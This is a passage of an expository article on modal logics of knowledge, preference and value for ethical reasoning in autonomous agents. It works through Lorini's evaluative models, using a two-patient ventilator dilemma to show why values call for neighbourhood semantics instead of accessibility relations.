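# Modal Logics of Knowledge, Values and Preference for Ethical Reasoning in Autonomous Agents

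## What does a logic need in order to describe an agent in an ethical dilemma?

Modal logics of knowledge, values and preference are formal languages for stating what an agent knows, what it values and which outcomes it ranks above others. Modal logic studies expressions that qualify a whole sentence, such as "necessarily", "it ought to be that" or "the agent knows that". Philosophers began developing logics of knowledge and of preference in the 1950s, and computer scientists have since used them to describe software agents and robots. Together, these logics can be used to state an ethical dilemma, a situation in which an agent has values that it knows it cannot satisfy together, and to derive what follows from it.

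*A Logic of Evaluation* (Lorini, 2021) proposes a logic with operators for knowledge, preference and value in a single language. It is intended as a contribution to machine ethics, the field that studies how artificial agents can take moral considerations into account. The three kinds of operator have different origins and rely on different kinds of structure. A small dilemma is enough to show what each of them does.

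### Two patients and one ventilator

A triage agent, which could be a doctor or a program that allocates equipment, has two patients in critical condition, A and B. Each will die without a ventilator, and the unit has only one. The agent values saving A. It also values saving B. And it knows that it cannot save both. (Lorini tells a similar story about a doctor called Ann, whose second patient arrives a few minutes after the first.)

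Let p stand for "the agent saves A" and q for "the agent saves B". Three outcomes are open:

| World | What happens | p | q | p ∧ q (both) | p ∨ q (at least one) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | The agent saves A only | true | false | false | true |
| w2 | The agent saves B only | false | true | false | true |
| w0 | The agent saves neither | false | false | false | false |

No sensible agent aims at w0, but an agent could bring it about by hesitating, and w0 is needed to express that saving one patient is better than saving none. The fourth combination, in which both patients live, is absent because the agent has already ruled it out.

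A language for this case must be able to express the outcomes, what the agent can rule out, which outcomes are better than others, and what the agent values. Ordinary propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", can express only the outcomes.

### Worlds, truth and accessibility

Logicians treat each outcome as a possible world, a complete way things might be, at which every sentence of the language is true or false. A world only has to be complete relative to the language, so if p and q are the only basic sentences, it need not specify the weather outside the hospital, and three worlds are enough. Each world includes both the agent's choice and its result, so the agent cannot tell which of the three is actual before it acts.

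The table gives the truth value of each sentence at each world. Each column shows a sentence's truth set, the set of worlds at which the sentence is true. The truth set of p is {w1}, that of q is {w2}, that of p ∨ q is {w1, w2}, and that of p ∧ q is empty.

"The agent knows that p" is harder, because the facts at a single world do not determine whether it is true. At w1 the agent does save A, but it may not know beforehand that it will. The standard solution, used since the 1960s, is a Kripke model, which adds an accessibility relation linking each world to those that matter for judging modal sentences there. The sentence □φ is true at a world w exactly when φ is true at every world accessible from w. The sentence ◇φ, equivalent to ¬□¬φ, is true at w exactly when φ is true at some world accessible from w. The meaning of □ depends on the relation. It expresses knowledge if the accessible worlds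 are those the agent cannot rule out, and something about preference if they are the worlds at least as good as the present one.

A formula is *valid* for a class of models if it is true at every world of every model in the class. An *axiom* is a formula assumed without proof, and a theorem is a formula derived from the axioms by fixed rules. A logic is *sound* if all its theorems are valid and *complete* if all the valid formulas are theorems. If a logic is both, every formula has either a proof or a counterexample, so a logician who fails to find a proof can look for a counterexample. An operator □ is *normal* if it distributes over implication, so that □(φ → ψ) and □φ together yield □ψ, and if it holds of every logical truth. Any operator defined as truth at all accessible worlds is normal, whatever the accessibility relation.

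### Knowledge as truth throughout an information set

This treatment of knowledge comes from the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 work began the formal study of epistemic logic, and Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) connected it to possible worlds. In the version now common in computer science and economics, one world is accessible from another if the agent cannot tell the two apart. The worlds the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one make up its information set, and Kφ, "the agent knows that φ", is true when φ is true in all of them.

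The triage agent's information set is {w0, w1, w2}. p ∧ q is false at every world in this set, so K¬(p ∧ q) is true, meaning that the agent knows it will not save both. It does not know whether it will save A, since p is true at w1 and false at w2. It does not even know that it will save someone, since p and q are both false at w0.

Being unable to tell two worlds apart is a reflexive, symmetric and transitive relation, which mathematicians call an equivalence relation. It divides all the worlds of a model into separate information sets with no overlap. The logic of knowledge that results has the name S5, and it is sound and complete for these models. One common list of its axioms matches properties of the accessibility relation almost line by line:

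| Axiom | Formula | Meaning | Property of the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | The agent accepts whatever it knows to follow from its knowledge | None |
| T | Kφ → φ | Whatever the agent knows is true | Every world is accessible from itself |
| 4 | Kφ → KKφ | The agent knows what it knows | Accessibility in two steps implies accessibility in one |
| 5 | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | The agent knows what it does not know | Two worlds accessible from a third are accessible from each other |

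Axiom K and the knowledge operator K are unrelated despite sharing a letter. Lorini uses the axiom φ → K¬K¬φ in place of 5, which yields the same theorems. We can check axiom 5 in the ventilator case. The agent does not know that p, and all three worlds lie in the same information set, so ¬Kp is true at each of them, and therefore K¬Kp is true as well.

These axioms describe an idealised knower. If ψ follows logically from φ, then φ → ψ is a logical truth, and the agent knows it because K is normal. If the agent also knows φ, Kψ follows by axiom K. The agent therefore knows every logical consequence of what it knows, however long the chain of reasoning, which critics call the problem of logical omniscience. Hintikka himself conceded that a real person "may fail to see that p entails q". An S5 agent that knows that the unit has one ventilator, that a ventilator serves one patient and that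 each patient needs one also knows that it cannot save both patients, so it cannot overlook its own dilemma. A hospital program with the same facts in its database could easily overlook it if nobody had written the code that combines them.

Hintikka rejected axiom 5 because he took the accessible situations to be those in which the agent knows at least as much as it does now. A situation in which the agent has learned something new is then accessible from the present one, but the present one is not accessible from it, and without this symmetry axiom 5 fails. He accepted axiom 4, but Timothy Williamson later attacked it, arguing that someone who knows something from slightly inexact observation may not know that they know it. Still, perfect introspection is a more natural assumption for an engineered agent whose stored information can all be inspected than for a human being.

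Under axiom T, an agent can know only what is true. If an unlisted ventilator in the corridor would let the agent save both patients, the agent does not *know* that it cannot save both, however confident it is. Describing a confident but mistaken agent takes a logic of belief, which drops T and usually requires only that the beliefs be consistent.

### Betterness

Knowledge leaves the three outcomes on a level. Ranking them takes a second relation: write w ⪯ v when v is at least as good as w. The usual requirements are that every world be at least as good as itself, and that the relation be transitive, so that if v is at least as good as w, and u at least as good as v, then u is at least as good as w. van Benthem (2008), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls such a relation "betterness". He chose the artificial word on purpose, to separate the bare comparison from everything else that people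 mean by "preference". Two worlds can stand to each other in these ways:

- v is strictly better than w, written w ≺ v, if w ⪯ v holds and v ⪯ w does not (or the other way round, with w the better one);
- the agent is indifferent between them, written w ~ v, if both hold;
- they are incomparable, written w ∥ v, if neither holds.

For the triage agent, assume for now that w1 and w2 are each strictly better than w0 and that w1 and w2 are incomparable.

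Incomparability and indifference both leave the agent with no reason to put one patient first, but they have different consequences when an outcome improves slightly. Suppose that in a variant of w1 the agent saves A and A also goes home a day earlier, and that this variant is strictly better than w1. If the agent were indifferent between w1 and w2, transitivity would make the variant strictly better than w2 too, and a single day in hospital would determine which patient lives. If w1 and w2 are incomparable, it does not follow that the variant is better than w2.

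Decision theorists and game theorists mostly rule out incomparability by working with total orders, in which any two outcomes are comparable. They do this because they want to represent preferences by numerical utilities, and if w1 and w2 each have a number, either one number is higher or the two are equal. Many logicians, van Benthem among them, prefer to treat totality as an extra assumption that some applications may not need. Some critics question even transitivity. For ethical dilemmas, it seems better to start without totality, because requiring it would mean assuming, before examining the case, that one life outranks the other or that the two tie exactly.

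As with knowledge, the relation defines an operator. The formula [⪯]φ is true at a world when φ is true at every world at least as good as that one, and ⟨⪯⟩φ is true when φ is true at some such world. At w0, ⟨⪯⟩p and ⟨⪯⟩q are both true because saving either A or B would be an improvement, but ⟨⪯⟩(p ∧ q) is false. At w1, the only world at least as good is w1 itself, so [⪯]p is true there.

Axioms K, T and 4 hold for this operator, and together they make up the logic S4. Axiom 5 fails in the three-world example. The formula [⪯]p is false at w0 because p is false there. Axiom 5 would then require [⪯]p to be false at every world at least as good as w0, but [⪯]p is true at w1, which is one of those worlds. This failure is desirable because a betterness relation that satisfied both T and 5 would be symmetric, so no world could be strictly better than another.

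The early preference logicians Halldén (*On the Logic of "Better"*, 1957) and von Wright (*The Logic of Preference*, 1963) added a connective for "better" that joins two sentences, instead of ranking worlds, and argued over which principles it should obey. Halldén's book is often taken as the beginning of the field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), both held that to prefer p to q is to prefer p-without-q to q-without-p. This principle fits the ventilator case, where to prefer saving A to saving B is to prefer w1 to w2, and a world in which both survive has no bearing on the preference.

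Rankings of worlds came into general use later, and they can reproduce the older comparisons between sentences. *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2009) sets out several ways of doing so and argues that von Wright had the most demanding one in mind, in which one sentence is preferable to another if every world where the first is true is strictly better than every world where the second is true. By that test, the triage agent prefers saving someone to saving no one, since w1 and w2 are both strictly better than w0, but it does not prefer saving A to saving B, or the reverse.

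### Values and neighbourhoods

The model must also represent the agent's values. Each value can be represented by the set of worlds that satisfy it, such as {w1} for saving A and {w2} for saving B. To represent several values, a neighbourhood function assigns each world a collection of such sets. Pacuit (2007), in *Neighborhood Semantics for Modal Logic*, suggests thinking of this collection as a list of the propositions that are necessary, known or believed at that world. The formula □φ is true at a world exactly when the truth set of φ is on that world's list.

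For the triage agent, the list is the same at all three worlds and has two entries, {w1} and {w2}. Vφ means "the agent considers φ a valuable state of affairs". Vp and Vq are both true because the truth set of p is {w1}, the truth set of q is {w2}, and both sets are on the list. But V(p ∧ q) is false because the truth set of p ∧ q is empty, and the empty set is not on the list. Pacuit uses a two-world model with the same pattern to show that neighbourhood operators need not be normal. No accessibility relation could produce this pattern, which is the main reason to treat values differently from knowledge.

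Neighbourhood functions generalise accessibility relations. Any relation becomes a neighbourhood function if the list for each world w consists of every set that includes all the worlds accessible from w. For the triage agent's knowledge, only the full set {w0, w1, w2} qualifies, so the agent knows only the sentences that are true in all three worlds. The converse translation works only if the overlap of all the sets on a list is itself on the list, together with every larger set that includes it. The agent's list of values does not meet this condition, since {w1} and {w2} do not overlap.

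Dana Scott and Richard Montague invented these models independently. The name comes from topology, where a neighbourhood of a point is a region around it. In *Neighborhood Semantics*, Pacuit traces this reading to a 1944 paper by McKinsey and Tarski. Scott and Montague kept the word but let any collection of sets serve as a world's neighbourhoods, so a neighbourhood of a world need not contain that world. For example, neither of the agent's two values at w0 contains w0. Krister Segerberg published basic results about the models in 1971, and for about fifteen years afterwards logicians studied them mostly for their mathematical interest.

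### From values to decisions

So far the betterness order has been an assumption. A modeller could set it by hand, but then nothing would connect it to the agent's values, and an agent that valued saving both patients could rank w0 highest without any contradiction in the model. Lorini argues that an ethical agent should instead compute its ranking from its values. In this step, which he calls "evaluation", the agent compares the outcomes it considers possible by which of its values each one satisfies.

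Von Wright distinguished intrinsic preferences, such as liking claret better than hock for its taste, from extrinsic ones, such as choosing claret on medical advice. Logicians now commonly model extrinsic preferences with two layers, a lower layer of reasons and an upper layer containing a ranking that depends on them. The reasons may be priorities, properties of the options or values. Lorini's logic takes this approach, with moral values in the lower layer. He sets aside goals that arise from desires or bodily needs, though he accepts that agents have them.

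The agent uses its knowledge twice. First, knowledge limits which outcomes the agent compares. In lecture slides on combining knowledge and preference (*Logic and Artificial Intelligence*), Pacuit (2011) asked whether to restrict preferences to information sets. Lorini does restrict them, so the triage agent ranks w0, w1 and w2 against one another and not against outcomes it has ruled out. The agent evaluates these outcomes by its values to form its preferences. It then combines those preferences with its knowledge to decide what to do, and acts on that decision.

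On this account, a dilemma always depends on the agent's information as well as its values. Lorini borrows a description from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who wrote that moral struggles come from "inconsistencies between value commitments and information". If a porter brings a second ventilator into the unit, the agent's information set gains an outcome in which both patients live. That outcome satisfies both values and is better than the other three, so the dilemma disappears even though the agent's values have not changed.

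## Why are values represented by neighbourhoods and not by an accessibility relation?

An accessibility relation would represent values more simply than a list of sets, but it fails when values conflict. It would link each world to the worlds that satisfy the agent's values, and "the agent values φ" would mean that φ is true at all of them. Standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of obligation, treats "it ought to be that" the same way, and this works only when obligations don't conflict.

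### From one conflict to every obligation

Let OA mean "it ought to be that A", and suppose that both A and not-A ought to be. If O is a normal operator, it follows in a few steps that everything ought to be:

1. OA and O¬A. This is the conflict.
2. O(A ∧ ¬A), by closure under conjunction: if each of two things ought to be, then so ought both together.
3. (A ∧ ¬A) → B, for any sentence B, because in classical logic a contradiction implies everything.
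4. OB, by closure under consequence: whatever follows from something that ought to be ought to be as well.

With an accessibility relation, OA means that A is true at every accessible world. If someone ought to keep a promise and also ought to break it, then OA and O¬A both hold, so no world can be accessible. Every sentence is then true at all accessible worlds, because there are none where it is false. It follows that everything is obligatory, including robbing a bank. Logicians call this deontic explosion. Standard deontic logic excludes this case with the axiom D, ¬(OA ∧ O¬A), which requires at least one accessible world, but this makes any description of such a conflict a contradiction.

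In the ventilator case, saving A and saving B are logically consistent, but the agent knows that it cannot do both. For a value operator restricted to the information set {w0, w1, w2}, p ∧ q is equivalent to a contradiction because it is false at all three worlds. Within that set it therefore implies anything, including ¬p ∧ ¬q. If V were closed under conjunction and consequence, an agent that valued saving each patient would also value letting both die.

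With a neighbourhood function, a logician can accept or reject such principles one at a time. Dalmonte, Lellmann and colleagues (2020), in *Hypersequent calculi for non-normal modal and deontic logics*, match each one to a condition on the list of sets. Applied to values, the conditions are these:

| Principle | Formula | What it requires of the list of values |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction (C) | (Vφ ∧ Vψ) → V(φ ∧ ψ) | The overlap of any two sets on the list is on the list |
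| Weakening (M) | V(φ ∧ ψ) → Vφ | Every set that includes a set on the list is on the list |
| Necessitation (N) | V⊤, where ⊤ is any logical truth | The set of all worlds is on the list |
| Equivalence (RE) | From φ ↔ ψ, infer Vφ ↔ Vψ | Nothing |

Weakening and equivalence together amount to closure under consequence. If φ implies χ, then φ is equivalent to φ ∧ χ, and weakening lets us drop the φ. Adding conjunction yields the distribution axiom K. From V(φ → ψ) and Vφ we get V((φ → ψ) ∧ φ), and since that conjunction implies ψ, we get Vψ. The four principles together give the smallest normal modal logic, so a modeller who chooses an accessibility relation accepts all of them.

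Adding Kripke's non-normal worlds to the relational models would not prevent the explosion. Every sentence of the form □φ is false at these worlds, so necessitation no longer holds. But conjunction and weakening, the principles that cause the explosion, still do.

Necessitation is a bad principle for values. If the full set {w0, w1, w2} had to be on the triage agent's list, the agent would value everything it knows, including the fact that it cannot save both patients. Logics of ability have a similar problem with conjunction. *Non-Normal Modal Description Logics (Extended Version)* (Dalmonte, Mazzullo and colleagues, 2023) describes a seller who can confirm an order, can partially confirm it and can reject it. If an accessibility relation interprets "can", these abilities together imply that the seller can do all three at once.

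### Conjunction

Lorini uses a story about a party to reject conjunction. Mary's dear friends Ann and Bob have just split up. She thinks it valuable to invite Ann and valuable to invite Bob, because leaving out either would be unfair. She does not think it valuable to invite both, because their meeting would be embarrassing and might spoil the evening for the other guests.

Let a stand for "Mary invites Ann" and b for "Mary invites Bob". There are four worlds: m0 (neither), m1 (Ann only), m2 (Bob only) and m3 (both). Suppose Mary's list contains only {m1, m3} and {m2, m3}. Then Va and Vb are true, and V(a ∧ b) is false because {m3} is not on the list.

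The model is fine, but the story is open to the objection that Mary may value inviting Ann only if Bob is not coming. Her value is then ¬b → a, and the matching value for Bob is ¬a → b. These are logically equivalent, since each means that at least one of the friends is invited. They are also consistent with her wish to keep the pair apart, ¬(a ∧ b), so she can value the conjunction of all three, which is that exactly one friend comes. On this reading, the example shows only that a value can be defeasible, meaning that it lapses in certain circumstances. It does not show that someone can value two things without valuing their conjunction.

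The rewriting has two drawbacks. If Mary invites only Ann, she satisfies every value on the rewritten list, so the description no longer shows that she was unfair to Bob. It also requires her to foresee every exception, which Hansson, in *The Varieties of Permission*, argues nobody can do for real norms. Suppose you have promised to meet your six-year-old nephew at the station, but on the way you find an accident victim who needs mouth-to-mouth resuscitation. This excuses you from the promise. But if the victim is bleeding from the mouth and has a deadly disease transmitted by blood, and you have a sore lip, the promise binds you again. A rule about promises that listed all its exceptions would have to mention murder and the prevention of wars. Hansson prefers to keep the simple rules as what W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, which other duties can override, and to weigh them against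 each other. Lorini's values can play the same role as these duties.

Mary also has to value ¬(a ∧ b), a value the story does not give her. With only the two sets above, m3 satisfies both of her values, so a ranking based on which values each world satisfies puts inviting both friends first. Denying V(a ∧ b) does not change this ranking.

The ventilator case is a better argument against conjunction, because B's arrival is not an exception to the value of saving A. A doctor might say that she values saving both, and Lorini's basic logic allows this. But Lorini also considers a stricter logic with value realism, in which an agent holds no value that it knows to be unachievable. A realistic agent can value saving A and value saving B, but it cannot value saving both, so conjunction must fail for such an agent in every dilemma of this kind.

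### Is giving up conjunction enough?

The explosion needs conjunction as well as consequence, so giving up conjunction is enough to stop it. To see this, take the triage agent's two values, {w1} and {w2}, and add every larger set. The list now has six entries:

{w1}, {w2}, {w0, w1}, {w0, w2}, {w1, w2}, {w0, w1, w2}

This list satisfies weakening and necessitation. It contains both original values and omits only the empty set and {w0}, so the agent does not value the impossible or letting both patients die. Weakening and necessitation therefore do not make the agent value everything, and rejecting weakening needs a separate reason.

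Obligations raise a complication that values do not. Vaz Silva and Skurt (2026), in *Modal Extensions for CLoN with Bi-neighborhood Semantics*, write a dilemma as Oφ ∧ Oψ ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ), where ◇ means "it is possible that". They then give two pairs of familiar moral principles, each of which turns a dilemma into a contradiction:

- "Ought implies can" together with conjunction. Conjunction gives O(φ ∧ ψ), so φ ∧ ψ must be possible, and it is not.
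- Axiom D together with closure under necessary consequence. Since φ and ψ cannot both hold, φ necessarily implies ¬ψ. From Oφ we get O¬ψ, and D forbids this alongside Oψ.

The derivation from D does not use conjunction. A logician who wants both dilemmas and closure under consequence must therefore give up D too. Lorini's logic has no counterpart of D for values, so it avoids this problem.

### Disjunction and weakening

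Lorini's example against disjunction is the doctor with two patients. She values saving the first and values saving the second, but Lorini denies that she values saving one or the other, since she is motivated to save both. The original triage model, with only {w1} and {w2} on the list, is already a countermodel because the set of worlds where p ∨ q is true, {w1, w2}, is not on the list.

The doctor does care whether at least one patient lives, but the model can express this without another value. Both w1 and w2 are better than w0, because each satisfies a value and w0 satisfies none.

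Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, holds almost the opposite of Lorini's view. Brink argues that in an insoluble conflict the *only* obligation is the disjunctive one, to satisfy one or the other of the conflicting prima facie obligations. The doctor ought to save A or B, but she is not obliged to save either one in particular. But Brink is writing about obligations all things considered, which result from weighing the considerations in a case, and Lorini's values are among the considerations to be weighed. An agent can reasonably start from p and q as separate values and conclude that it ought to bring about p ∨ q.

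This distinction also keeps a value from implying every weaker proposition. Lorini's example comes from the covid-19 pandemic. Mary thinks that children should return to school with social distancing and masks, but it does not follow that she thinks they should return with or without these precautions. Let s1 be the world where schools open with precautions, s2 the world where they open without them, and s0 the world where they stay closed. Her only value is {s1}. The set of worlds where schools open is {s1, s2}, which is not one of her values.

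Mary's value *requires* the schools to open, since she cannot get what she wants otherwise, and a defender of weakening will say that she therefore wants them to open. But a set on the list also determines which worlds *satisfy* the value. If {s1, s2} were on it, opening without masks would satisfy one of Mary's values, and she sees no value in that. The legal philosopher Alf Ross raised the same difficulty for obligations in 1944. If you ought to post a letter, weakening implies that you ought to post it or burn it, and you could satisfy that second obligation by burning it.

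The ventilator case may provide a stronger argument. The agent knows that if it saves B, it does not save A, so q implies ¬p within its information set. By weakening, an agent that values saving B would then also value *not saving A*, which is the set {w0, w2} in the six-entry list above. No decent doctor holds this value, and including it would distort the ranking, because letting both patients die would satisfy a value that saving A does not.

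Weakening would cause problems even if no values conflicted. Lorini's basic logic allows utopian values, such as peace for a committed pacifist who knows that human conflict is unavoidable. No world in the pacifist's information set satisfies peace, so its truth set there is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so under weakening this one value would turn every state of affairs into a value.

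Weakening also implies closure under disjunction, since p implies p ∨ q. Anyone persuaded by the doctor example has to reject both.

### Logics that keep more of the classical principles

Bernard Williams argued against the conjunction principle for "ought" in "Ethical Consistency" (1965). He rejected every application of it, and Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, considers this too crude. A well-known example from John Horty shows why. Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and Smith ought not to fight. These obligations do not conflict, and Smith plainly ought to perform alternative service. But deriving this requires combining the two obligations, which a logic without the conjunction principle cannot do.

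Bas van Fraassen's "Values and the Heart's Command" (1973) mostly attacks the assumption that dilemmas are impossible, which he traces to the "axiological thesis", roughly the claim that what ought to be is what is best. *On the Non-Neutrality of Deontic Logic* reconstructs the argument in premises. The view that some conflicts are unresolvable is a tenable ethical position, and the axiological thesis rules such conflicts out. A thesis of metaethics should not rule out a tenable ethical position, so the axiological thesis is not a thesis of metaethics, and deontic logic should not rest on it. The vulnerable premise is that the axiological thesis rules out unresolvable conflicts. This is true if there must be a single best outcome (or several that tie), but a betterness order with incomparable worlds leaves room for conflict.

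Van Fraassen ends by sketching an alternative in which each world has a score, the set of imperatives it fulfils. A ought to be the case if some A-world has a score that is not included in the score of any world where A is false. In the ventilator case, with the imperatives "save A" and "save B", it follows that the agent ought to save A and ought to save B, but not that it ought to save both. The alternative also gives the right answer in the Smith case, because a world with service and no fighting fulfils both imperatives and no world without service does.

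This "ought" obeys weakening, because if an A-world passes the test for A, it also passes the test for anything that A implies. The agent therefore ought to save A or B, as Brink says. It also ought *not* to save A, since saving B rules that out, but this only means that there is an undefeated case for an outcome in which A is not saved. Lorini's logic defines "the agent can rationally choose φ" to mean that φ is true at some world in the information set and at every world at least as good as that one. Since a world is "at least as good" as another if it satisfies every value that the other satisfies, this is van Fraassen's condition with values in place of imperatives. So weakening holds for what the agent can choose but not for what it values, which seems right.

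*Moral dilemmas and nonmonotonic logic* (Horty, 1994) connects van Fraassen's sketch with default logic, a formalism for rules that apply unless something blocks them. If "save A" and "save B" are two such rules and cannot both apply, the reasoning can end in two coherent sets of conclusions, called extensions, one containing p and the other q. Horty's later book *Reasons as Defaults* offers two ways to derive obligations from the same extensions. If an obligation needs the support of at least one extension, the agent ought to save A and ought to save B, as van Fraassen holds. If it needs the support of all extensions, the agent ought only to save A or B, as Brink holds.

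Brian Chellas took a more direct approach and built a minimal deontic logic on neighbourhood models. It drops conjunction but keeps weakening, and it rules out only obligations to do the impossible. Dalmonte and colleagues describe a similar logic, with necessitation added, as a meaningful minimal system of deontic logic. The six-entry list above is a model of that system.

In these weaker logics, a modeller can also exclude conflicts between two obligations while allowing conflicts among three. Suppose you must keep your phone on for an urgent call, attend your child's school play, and not have your phone on at the play. You can meet any two of these obligations, but not all three. If the logic doesn't combine separate obligations into one, axiom D does not exclude this case, because no obligation is the negation of another. To exclude it, the modeller needs a separate rule against three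 obligations that cannot be met together.

Lou Goble restricted the other step in the derivation, consequence. In *A logic for deontic dilemmas* (2005), an obligation passes to its consequences only if what it requires is also permitted, meaning that the opposite is not obligatory. If A and not-A are both obligatory, neither is permitted, and nothing further follows from either. Obligations outside the conflict behave normally. However, a user often has to add permissions by hand before ordinary inferences go through. Goble's *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* (2009) tests several conflict-tolerant logics against three criteria of adequacy, finds them all unsatisfactory and proposes another.

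### Changing the negation

Paraconsistent logics can also keep both conjunction and consequence while blocking the step from a contradiction to everything. Newton da Costa and Walter Carnielli proposed the first deontic one in 1986. *Swap Kripke models for deontic LFI's* (Vaz and Coniglio, 2025) gives it a full semantics and extends it to an infinite hierarchy of systems. The models keep the accessibility relation but allow a sentence and its negation to be true at the same world, so OA and O¬A can both hold without implying OB. The language can also express that a particular sentence behaves classically, and a contradiction involving that sentence still implies everything.

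Vaz and Coniglio apply the hierarchy to dilemmas of different strength. A student who must choose between a Friday class and a favourite band's concert has a weak dilemma, which the original 1986 system can describe. A mother in a Nazi camp who must choose which of her two children will live has a strong one. The prohibition in her case involves a classical negation, and the 1986 system explodes. Systems higher in the hierarchy can represent her dilemma, though Vaz and Coniglio leave open whether the distinction matters in real situations.

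This approach seems unsuited to the ventilator case. With an accessibility relation, the obligations to save each patient combine into an obligation to save both. The agent cannot meet that obligation because the unit doesn't have enough ventilators, and this shortage has little to do with the meaning of "not". Vaz and Coniglio note that paraconsistency alone may not solve the problem if the "not" in "not possible" is classical.

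Vaz Silva and Skurt combine a very weak negation with neighbourhoods, partly to avoid a commitment to conjunction. In their models, each sentence has one set of worlds that verify it and another that reject it, and the two sets may overlap or leave out some worlds. The technique comes from bi-neighbourhood models, which list pairs of sets instead of single sets. Each pair gives a lower and an upper bound on the truth sets that count. Vaz Silva and Skurt aim to describe dilemmas between obligations that nothing overrides, while keeping the usual moral principles. They see it as a major drawback that one must accept some contradictions as true. The negation is also so weak that "not not A" no longer implies A, which would seriously hamper an agent working out what it can rule out.

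Lorini needs none of this, because the formula Vp ∧ Vq ∧ K¬(p ∧ q) is consistent in classical logic as long as V has few enough closure principles.

### The principle that remains

Lorini keeps only closure under equivalence. Every neighbourhood operator satisfies this rule, because the operator depends only on a sentence's truth set, and equivalent sentences have the same truth set. The rule is also the only assumption of Vaz Silva and Skurt's basic logic.

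Lorini's version is stronger than the usual rule. Its axiom, K(φ ↔ ψ) → (Vφ → Vψ), applies whenever the agent *knows* that φ and ψ are true in the same cases, even if they are not logically equivalent. The usual rule follows from this axiom. If φ ↔ ψ is a theorem, the agent knows it, because knowledge is a normal operator, and the axiom then applies in both directions.

The axiom is implausible as a description of people, since someone can value one thing without noticing that it always comes with another. Lorini defends it as a norm for a rational agent with unlimited resources, which would immediately value ψ as well as φ on learning that the two coincide. The logic of knowledge already assumes an agent that never misses a logical consequence, so the axiom does not idealise the agent's reasoning any further. But it does assume that two descriptions of the same worlds never differ in what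 makes them worth caring about. In the ventilator case, the agent values saving B and knows that this coincides with saving B and not saving A, so it must value the combination too.

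## How does an agent's ranking of outcomes follow from its values and knowledge?

A rule can compute an agent's ranking of the worlds from the agent's list of values. Lorini uses the inclusion criterion, on which world v is at least as good as world w exactly when v satisfies every value that w satisfies. The agent's knowledge determines which worlds the rule compares.

### The evaluative model

Lorini calls his structures evaluative models. Each has five components:

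- a non-empty set of worlds;
- for each agent i, an equivalence relation ≡ᵢ between the worlds that i cannot tell apart, so that ≡ᵢ(w), the set of all worlds linked to w, is i's information set at w;
- a neighbourhood function N, which gives agent i at world w a list N(i,w) of sets of worlds, the agent's values;
- for each agent i, a betterness order ⪯ᵢ;
- a valuation, which fixes the basic sentences that are true at each world. These include ordinary ones such as p and q, and a special one for each agent, idᵢ, meaning "this world is ideal for i".

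Let Sat(i,w) be the values on i's list at w that w itself satisfies, meaning the sets in N(i,w) that contain w. Five constraints connect the components:

| | Constraint | In words |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If w ⪯ᵢ v, then w ≡ᵢ v | An agent ranks only worlds that it cannot tell apart |
| C2 | If X ∈ N(i,w), then X ⊆ ≡ᵢ(w) | A value contains only worlds from the information set |
| C3 | If w ≡ᵢ v, then N(i,w) = N(i,v) | An agent has the same values throughout its information set |
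| C4 | w ⪯ᵢ v if and only if Sat(i,w) ⊆ Sat(i,v) | The inclusion criterion |
| C5 | idᵢ is true at w if and only if Sat(i,w) = N(i,w) | A world is ideal if it satisfies all the agent's values |

C3 gives agents introspection about their values. If an agent values φ at one world, it values φ at every world it cannot tell apart from that one, so it knows that it values φ.

C4 needs a small repair because it can conflict with C1, under which the agent cannot rank worlds in different information sets against each other. The empty set is a subset of every set, so C4 makes a world that satisfies none of the agent's values no better than any other world in the model, including those in other information sets. The natural solution is to apply C4 only to pairs of worlds within one information set.

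With that reading, once the modeller has chosen the worlds, the information sets and the values, C4 fixes the order and C5 fixes the ideal worlds. The order is reflexive and transitive because set inclusion is, but it is often not total. For example, if an agent has ten values, a world that satisfies only the first nine is incomparable with a world that satisfies only the tenth.

Ranking worlds by inclusion deliberately leaves some pairs unranked. Counting or weighting the values would rank more pairs, but only by assuming how values trade off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general scheme by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in which an agent compares options by their sets of relevant properties, using a "weighing relation" over combinations of properties. Inclusion is the weakest weighing relation that ranks one world at least as good as another whenever it satisfies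 every value the other satisfies.

As before, Kᵢφ is true at w if φ is true throughout the information set ≡ᵢ(w), and [⪯ᵢ]φ is true at w if φ is true at every world at least as good as w. C5 determines when idᵢ is true. Vᵢφ is true at w if the set of worlds in ≡ᵢ(w) where φ is true belongs to N(i,w). Because this clause depends only on worlds in the information set, the equivalence axiom applies to any two sentences that are true at the same worlds in that set, even if they differ elsewhere.

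### The ventilator case, computed

The triage agent's information set is {w0, w1, w2}, and its values are {w1}, saving A, and {w2}, saving B. Its ranking, so far only an assumption, now follows:

| World | Outcome | Values satisfied | Worlds at least as good | Ideal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | Neither patient lives | None | w0, w1, w2 | No |
| w1 | A lives | {w1} | w1 | No |
| w2 | B lives | {w2} | w2 | No |

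So w1 and w2 are both strictly better than w0. They are incomparable, because each satisfies a value that the other does not.

If the porter brings the second ventilator, this adds a world, w3, in which both patients live. "The agent saves A" becomes the set {w1, w3}, and "the agent saves B" becomes {w2, w3}. World w3 is ideal, but the agent still cannot compare w1 with w2.

Lorini defines two optional conditions on models. *Value realism* requires every value on an agent's list to contain at least one world from the agent's information set. Given C2, this means that the empty set is not on the list. *Value consistency* requires every information set to contain at least one ideal world. Consistency implies realism, because an ideal world belongs to every value, so no value can be empty. Realism can hold without consistency, as in the original ventilator case, where the agent can achieve either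 value but not both. With two ventilators, both conditions hold.

An agent that violates realism can still rank worlds sensibly. The pacifist's value of peace is the empty set, so it never appears in Sat(i,w) and cannot affect the order. This fits the view, which Lorini takes from Castelfranchi and Paglieri, that unrealistic values do not influence preferences. By C5, however, a single unachievable value leaves the agent without any ideal world.

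Realism also has an awkward consequence after a decision. Once the triage agent knows that it has saved A and not B, its information set is {w1}, and "the agent saves B" is false in w1. A realistic agent can no longer value having saved B, even as something it failed to do, whereas the basic logic allows it to keep that value.

### Which closure principles change the ranking?

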